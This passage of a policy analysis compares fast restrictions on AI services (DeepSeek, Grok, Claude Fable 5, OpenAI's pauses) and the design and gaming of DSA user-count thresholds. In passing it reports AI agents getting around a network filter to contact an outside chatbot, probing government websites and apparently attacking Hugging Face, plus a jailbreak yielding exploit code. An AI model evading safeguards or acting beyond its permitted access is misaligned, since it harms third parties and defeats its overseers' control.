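The Garante's press release about the order, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), says that millions of people had downloaded DeepSeek in a few days. The order itself, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), contains no such figure, and its grounds could apply even to a service with 500 Italian users. They include a privacy policy available only in English, the storage of data in China without the required safeguards, the lack of a representative in the EU and an inadequate reply to the Garante's questions.

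The order probably had less effect than the headlines suggested. On the day of the order, the app was already unavailable in Italian app stores, but the website still worked and people with accounts could still log in. The order also covered only the companies' own service, so it did not affect copies of the open-weight model on other people's computers.

Other governments mostly restricted their own staff. On 31 January, Taiwan's digital ministry told public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, because of the risk to information security. On 4 February, Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek from government devices, also for security reasons. A government can issue such a ban quickly because it is instructing its own employees and doesn't have to prove that the company broke a law.

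Several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in early February. The data protection authority then found shortcomings in how the company handled personal data and recommended that it suspend the app. The recommendation was not binding, so the suspension depended on DeepSeek's cooperation. The company agreed, and new downloads stopped nationwide on 15 February, although people who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days later.

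### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. X already had hundreds of millions of users, so the surge was in the use of one function rather than in the number of people on the service. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some of children.

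Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did so the next day. Both governments objected to nonconsensual sexual images, and neither needed to know how many people used Grok. The estimate of 3 million images did not come out until 22 January.

European authorities moved quickly to investigate but not to restrict. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its documents about Grok, and opened formal proceedings on 26 January. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. Meanwhile, X itself limited the function to paying subscribers and then blocked some kinds of edits.

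The Garante had dealt with a wider group of image and voice tools. After several complaints about deepfakes, it opened an inquiry and warned users of platforms such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff (Garante, 2026). The warning could discourage someone from making an image, but it did not require the companies that run these platforms to change their products.

A monthly user count would have shown almost nothing in this case. A count of image requests would have shown the jump, but not what the images depicted. A regulator would have learned more from a daily count of complaints or a sample of the images.

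### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while only a small number of trusted partners received Mythos 5. Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order took effect immediately and applied even to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

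The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which is based on a copy of the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says the company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards.

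According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

The government's own explanation is less specific. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee in July that the decision was based on "the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

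The two accounts are compatible. The Amazon report probably set off the review, and the government then judged the model too risky to spread. "Dissemination" more likely refers to who could get access than to the number of users. The order covered Mythos 5, which had few users, and it restricted foreigners while leaving Americans free to use both models.

The way the restrictions ended also suggests that the government was more concerned with who had access to the models than with how many people used them. On 26 June, it allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could approve its users one by one.

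The only usage figure came from Anthropic, which objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been out for three days, so the company was probably counting everyone who could have used it. An authority that mistook this figure for the number of active users could greatly overestimate the model's uptake.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. It said every model it tested, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, suspending Fable 5 took almost no capability away from attackers. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and the jailbreak report could still have mattered as a sign that worse jailbreaks were possible.

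Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The controls ended on 30 June after 18 days, and customers regained access on 1 July.

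### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 followed incidents during testing and training. On 20 July, the company found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

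On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead links the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

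OpenAI chose to make both pauses, so they had no legal ground.

### The powers that allow speed

Under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, a national authority can limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The Italian authority used this power for both of its orders, which took effect on receipt, before a full investigation. An authority needs evidence of a breach to use the power, but it doesn't have to show how many people the breach affects.

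That speed is harder to achieve against a company with a main office in the EU, because the authority in that office's country normally leads the case. Under Article 66, another country's authority can act on its own only in exceptional circumstances, within its own territory and for at most three months. The Garante could act alone in March 2023 because OpenAI had no EU office at the time.

The American order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The Bureau of Industry and Security can send one without a public consultation, and Kessler said it did not need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application requires. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic:

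- a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security
- a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia

Neither ground clearly covers a chatbot. Mayer Brown points out that the bureau said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau did not already have it. The rule on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, while the letter restricted foreigners of every nationality.

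The government's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough, since export rules do not treat every program as source code merely because an expert might reconstruct the code from it. The essay also notes that the rules exempt widely disseminated software. If that exemption covered Fable 5, wide availability would have weakened the government's case.

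A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

The European Commission has a comparable power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026. A provider that refuses to restrict or withdraw its model can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power does not depend on a user threshold, but the Act sets no emergency timetable for using it, and the Commission would normally want to request information or evaluate the model first. If a future model like Fable 5 had a fault that made it dangerous within three days, a careful evaluation could easily come too late.

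The DSA offers two faster routes. Under one, the Commission can order interim measures before it finishes its investigation if a designated service seems to be breaking the rules and its users could suffer serious damage. When the Commission opened proceedings over Grok, it said it might order interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes.

The second route is the crisis mechanism in Article 36, for extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU. The procedure has three steps:

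1. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, recommends action.
2. The Commission orders one or more designated services to assess whether they contribute to the threat, to take proportionate measures against it and to report back.
3. The measures last for up to three months, and the Commission can extend them once by up to three more.

The service chooses the specific measures itself. An order requires a threat, which could be a wave of AI-written advice to drink a poisonous "cure" during an epidemic. A chatbot gaining 50 million users in a week would not be enough on its own. The mechanism covers only services that the Commission has designated based on their user counts, but crossing the user threshold does not trigger it.

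### Testing the explanation

One explanation is that wide use draws attention and increases the potential harm, while the legal ground for acting is a breach, an incident or a security concern. The table compares the main cases. "None known" means public accounts of the decision mention no usage figure.

| Case | Surge or problem visible | First act | Delay | Stated ground | Usage figure in the decision |
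|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 20 March 2023 (leak) | 30 March 2023 | 10 days | Breaches of the GDPR | None |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 20 January 2025 (new model) | 30 January 2025 | 10 days | Breaches of the GDPR | None |
| DeepSeek, Taiwan | 20 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 11 days | Information security | None known |
| DeepSeek, Australia | 20 January 2025 | 4 February 2025 | 15 days | Security of government systems | None known |
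| DeepSeek app, South Korea | 20 January 2025 | 15 February 2025, by agreement | 26 days | Shortcomings in data protection | None known |
| Grok, Indonesia | Late December 2025 | 10 January 2026 | About 2 weeks | Sexual images without consent | None known |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US | 9 June 2026 (release) | 12 June 2026 | 3 days | National security | None known |
| OpenAI's first pause | 20 July 2026 (discovery) | Announced 18 August 2026 | 29 days or less | Company's own decision | None known |
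| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September 2026 | 5 days or less | Company's own decision | None known |

The legal half of the explanation is well supported, since no public authority in the table is known to have relied on a user count or growth rate. The half about wide use fits the Italian cases best. Both press releases about DeepSeek mention millions of people, and the order against ChatGPT begins by mentioning media coverage of ChatGPT.

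Italy's order against DeepSeek comes closest to a response set off by growth. The security firm Wiz had reported an exposed DeepSeek database the day before the order, but neither the order nor the press releases cite a leak. The faults in the privacy policy probably mattered to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, only once people were downloading the app in large numbers. News coverage drew its attention to DeepSeek without any reporting system, and a trigger based on growth rate would have done so at about the same time.

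Taiwan's and Australia's government-wide bans on DeepSeek are weaker examples of a response to rapid uptake. Neither government imposed a similar ban on ChatGPT when its use soared in 2023, so DeepSeek's Chinese origin probably mattered more than its growth. Popularity may have affected the timing, since governments have little reason to ban an app their staff have never heard of.

The explanation fails for models with few or no users. The American order treated Mythos 5 and Fable 5 alike, although one had a small group of users and the other was on general release. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners before its launch because of its advanced capabilities. OpenAI's own pauses concerned systems in testing or training. In each case, a model's capabilities or actions were enough to prompt a response.

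A proposal that came out of the Fable 5 dispute also leaves out the number of users. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for jailbreak severity. It would score how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how little effort it takes and how easily others can find it. A count of users would still help decide which of two equally severe jailbreaks to fix first, because the more popular model probably has more people trying to misuse it.

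These cases can't show how often authorities ignore a surge, because they were all chosen for their fast response. A list of five surges that led to fast restrictions would look the same whether authorities had reacted to every surge or to only five out of 100.

A better test would be to list every AI service that gained at least 1 million users in a month, then count how many faced a binding restriction within 60 days. Doing the same for services that grew slowly would show whether speed makes a difference. If 10% of the fast-growing services and 9% of the slow ones faced restrictions, sudden growth would explain almost nothing. Researchers would also have to record breaches and security incidents in both groups, because a service with more users has more people who might find and report a fault.

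## How triggers have been tested, disputed and gamed

Until researchers make such a comparison, OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT search in the EU allow a much smaller test. Suppose a rule had required the Commission to review any service whose six-month average had at least doubled within six months, to 10 million users or more.

### A growth rule applied to ChatGPT search

| Figure published | Average monthly users | Growth factor | Growth rule met | 45-million threshold met |
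|---|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2025 | 11.2 million | No earlier figure | Can't tell | No |
| By 22 April 2025 | 41.3 million | 3.7 | Yes | No |
| By 22 October 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 27 April 2026 | 159.1 million | 1.3 | No | Yes |
| By December 2026 | 185.6 million | 1.2 | No | Yes |

The growth rule would have started a review in April 2025, half a year before OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search had more than 45 million users. In 2026 the service had 159 million users, its highest number, but its growth had slowed and it no longer met the rule. Duties that depended on continued growth would have ended then. A growth rule can therefore start a review early, but a level trigger, based on the number of users, is needed to keep the duties in place.

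The half-year lead depends on the numbers in the rule. With a minimum of 50 million users instead of 10 million, the growth rule would have gained no time. A level trigger at 40 million would have started a review as early as the growth rule with the 10 million minimum. A level trigger at 10 million would have started one about three months earlier, because it doesn't have to compare two figures. However, it would also have covered slow-growing services of that size, which the growth rule would not.

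ChatGPT's figures alone can't show how often the growth rule would raise false alarms, especially since ChatGPT was already known to have grown fast. The launch of its search function also inflated the first growth factor. The growth rule would probably not have flagged Shein any earlier than the level threshold, because the figure Shein reported was already far above that threshold.

A fairer test would set the rule first and then apply it to the figures that all online platforms and search engines have had to publish since February 2023. If, for example, 20 services met the growth rule and four later passed 45 million users, 16 of the reviews would have been of services that stayed below the threshold. The test would still not show whether earlier reviews prevent harm.

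A level trigger can also keep duties in place for too long. Stripchat had the heavier duties for about 17 months, and for at least 12 of those its average was below 45 million users. But the slow exit also prevents a company from escaping its duties by holding down its user count for a few months.

### Who counts as a user

Zalando, an online fashion shop, went to court over its user count. It sells its own goods and lets other companies sell through its "Partner Programme", but only the partner sales make it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted more than 83 million monthly users, while Zalando, basing its figure on the value of the partners' sales, claimed about 30 million.

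The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, sided with the Commission against Zalando on 3 September 2025. According to *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), people count as users if they have seen information from a partner, even if they buy nothing. Some products came from both Zalando and its partners, and their pages named the seller only after the customer had chosen a size. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen partner information, so the Commission could count all of them.

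Sales are a poor guide to how many people have seen partners' products. Zalando's estimate implies that partners made about 36% of sales. If 36% of product pages also showed partners' goods and each visitor looked at two random pages, about 59% of visitors, or 49 million people, would see at least one such page. That number is already above the threshold, and it would rise to about 74 million if each visitor looked at five pages.

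The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot. If its provider didn't record which users received answers based on a web search, the Commission could argue that every user counts. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, but it can also make the count much too high.

Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*). It argues, among other things, that the court wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). If Zalando wins on these points, the Commission may need better evidence before it counts all users of a mixed service.

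### Whether a user threshold is lawful

Amazon, by contrast, had itself reported more than 45 million users and did not dispute the number, but argued that the threshold was unlawful. It said that illegal products are more common on small marketplaces because large ones protect their reputation. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union answered that a marketplace with good checks in the past could still expose many people to illegal products in the future.

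Amazon also proposed designating services by qualitative criteria, such as their effect on society. The court noted, and Amazon had not disputed, that this would require case-by-case assessment and make designation slower and more expensive. But a numerical threshold doesn't always avoid this problem, since the Commission still spent ten months on ChatGPT's designation.

Another objection was that a service can reach much of one country's population and remain below the EU threshold. For example, a chatbot used by 8 million of a country's 10 million residents would fall below it. The court found such services less likely to create risks at EU level. Even if that is true, the threshold is no use for detecting a sudden national surge.

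The court accepted that the heavier duties interfere with the freedom to run a business, but found the interference justified. It would have overturned the threshold only if lawmakers had made a manifestly inappropriate choice. The judgment therefore supports the legality of a user threshold much more than the particular figure of 45 million. Amazon has appealed (Tar, 2026, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*).

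### Who sets the counting method

Meta and TikTok challenged the yearly fees that designated services pay for their own supervision. The fees depend partly on user numbers. Companies had counted their users in different ways, and some kept their methods confidential, so the Commission estimated user numbers for 2023 itself, using data from Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' figures and asked for more information where necessary.

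In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union allowed both the common method and the outside data. But it annulled the fee decision because the Commission had put the method in an annex to the decision. The method should have been in a delegated act, which requires consultation with national experts and lets the European Parliament and the Council object. Meta won on the same ground.

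The court also said that the number of users must mean the same thing throughout the DSA. A method written for fees could therefore affect designations, even though the two uses need different kinds of accuracy. Suppose three services have 100, 60 and 40 million users, and the method overestimates each by 20%. Fees based on each service's share of the total would not change, but the smallest service would appear to have 48 million users and cross the threshold.

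The annulled fees stay in force for up to 12 months. That period starts when the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), but on the date of the judgments according to DSA Observatory's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*. On the Court's account, an appeal would postpone the deadline. If nobody appealed, the judgments became final around 20 November 2025, and the Commission had until around 20 November 2026 to replace the decisions.

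MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports new cases by Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat, partly over user numbers. Brandstätter's *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (2026) warns that smaller and hybrid services may not know whether they exceed 45 million users until the counting method is clearer.

### How companies could game a count

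These judgments concern disagreements over method, not falsified numbers. Still, Zalando had 30 million users by one method and 83 million by another, which shows how much a company could gain from choosing its own method.

**Redefining "active".** A company could stay below a level threshold by raising the minimum number of messages that makes someone an active user. To avoid a growth trigger, it could switch from a broad definition to a narrow one. If the broad count rises from 12 to 25 million users and the narrow count from 9 to 19 million, use has more than doubled by either definition. But a company that switched definitions between the two counts would report a rise from 12 to 19 million, or 58%.

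The law can fix the definition and require companies to recalculate earlier figures after any change. This makes the rule slower to adapt, and companies have to keep old usage data for longer. The Digital Markets Act uses a lighter method. According to Prighter's copy of its annex, companies must avoid overcounting or undercounting users and explain how they counted. The authority then has to check each explanation.

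**Splitting a service.** A company with 60 million users could divide its chatbot into a homework app and an office app, each with 35 million users. About 10 million people would use both, and neither app would reach the threshold. An authority could count the two apps together, but adding their figures would count those 10 million people twice and give a total of 70 million. Removing the duplicates means matching people's accounts across apps, which intrudes on their privacy. The Digital Markets Act forbids splitting a service to avoid its thresholds, but companies can have good reasons to offer separate apps.

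**Leaving out people who aren't signed in.** Suppose a chatbot has 40 million users with accounts, and 15 million other devices connect without signing in. If 5 million of those devices belong to people already counted, the true total is 50 million. Counting only accounts gives 40 million, and adding every device gives 55 million. The authority could use 55 million unless the company can show which devices are duplicates. That may be unfair to a company that collects little data, and it could lead other companies to require all users to have accounts.

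**Selling through resellers.** If a developer sells its model through other companies, its users may appear only in those companies' figures. The authority could require resellers to report, as the Joint Research Centre study proposes, but that could involve hundreds of firms. It could more easily compare the developer's token totals with its reported users. If tokens sold through resellers rise fivefold while reported users stay level, the authority has a reason to ask why. Use by AI agents could also cause the rise, so the comparison would not prove that the developer was hiding users.

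A company could also slow its launch to stay just below a growth threshold. For example, if the threshold is a doubling within six months, use that grows by 90% every six months never reaches it but still grows 3.6-fold in a year. A second test over 12 months would catch this. Slowing a launch is partly welcome, though, because it gives the authority more time to study the model.

Mehta draws on a similar problem in banking. Banks can choose favourable assumptions when they calculate how risky their assets are, so the latest Basel rules don't let a bank's own figure count as less than 72.5% of the figure from a standard calculation. Mehta wants a standard calculation to set a floor for his AI risk score too, along with outside audits and penalties for misreporting.

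The same kind of floor could work for user counts. If a standard outside estimate gives 70 million users and the company reports 40 million, the rule would use about 51 million. The company could ask for an audit if it thought the estimate was wrong. The floor would limit how much a company could gain from its choice of method, but an outside estimate that is too high could push a small service over the threshold.

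Checking counts takes staff. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the work covered by the fees cost €42.56 million in 2025 and took the equivalent of about 138 full-time employees. That is almost six employees for each of the 24 services designated as of the end of that year. Checking counts is only a small part of that work, but it would still make sense to save the closest checks for services near a threshold.

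### What stock-market halts show

Stock exchanges have much more experience with automatic triggers. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved by 5%. A move of 7% ended trading for the day. Prices fell far enough to close the market early on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

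The American rule also halts trading for 15 minutes, but only after the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. A fall of 13% causes another 15-minute halt, and one of 20% closes the market for the day. In March 2020, the index fell by 7% on four days. Trading resumed each time, and the fall never reached 13%. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. But the exchanges in the group were reviewing their own rule, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts.

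One likely reason for the different results is the distance between the thresholds. After the first halt in China, another fall of 2 percentage points was enough to close the market, so traders had a reason to sell while they still could. In the United States, the next threshold was 6 points away and would have caused only another short halt. But the markets also differed in other ways, as Chinese investors were worried about a weaker currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders.

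A user threshold could cause a similar rush. If an authority announced that a chatbot had to stop accepting new users at 45 million, people might hurry to open accounts once it reached 43 million and push it over the threshold. They would have no reason to hurry if crossing the threshold only required the company to answer questions. Any freeze on new users should therefore come at a much higher level, or only after an authority has looked at the case.

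Automatic restrictions are harder to justify for AI models than for stock markets. An exchange can calculate a share index from its own trades within seconds, while an authority may wait months for a user count. A trading halt lasts minutes, but suspending a model could interrupt the work of every hospital or bank that relies on it. Trading halts are also meant to calm sharp falls in prices, whereas a rise in users may be harmless.

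### Rehearsing a response

Exercises could show, before a real emergency, whether an authority can act on a trigger. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two exercises in 2024 in which officials and company staff talked through cyber incidents involving AI. The agency used the lessons in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, which explains what information companies can voluntarily share about such incidents. The exercises covered security incidents, so they did not test how an authority should respond to a jump in use.

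Mehta proposes exercises that come closer to this. The scenarios include a theft attempt by an insider, an attack on the software used to train a model, and a sudden rise in capability at several laboratories. Organisers would measure how quickly participants assess a report, how many protective measures they adopt and how long a security breach lasts, then compare the results with those of teams that follow existing procedures. The exercises are only planned, and the paper reports no experiments.

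An exercise on sudden uptake could use a similar comparison. Two teams would receive the same invented user counts, but only one team would have a fixed trigger. Some jumps in the counts would represent real growth, while others would come from bots or a new definition of "active". The organisers could compare how many days each team took to question the provider, and how often each team restricted a model that had not gained any real users.
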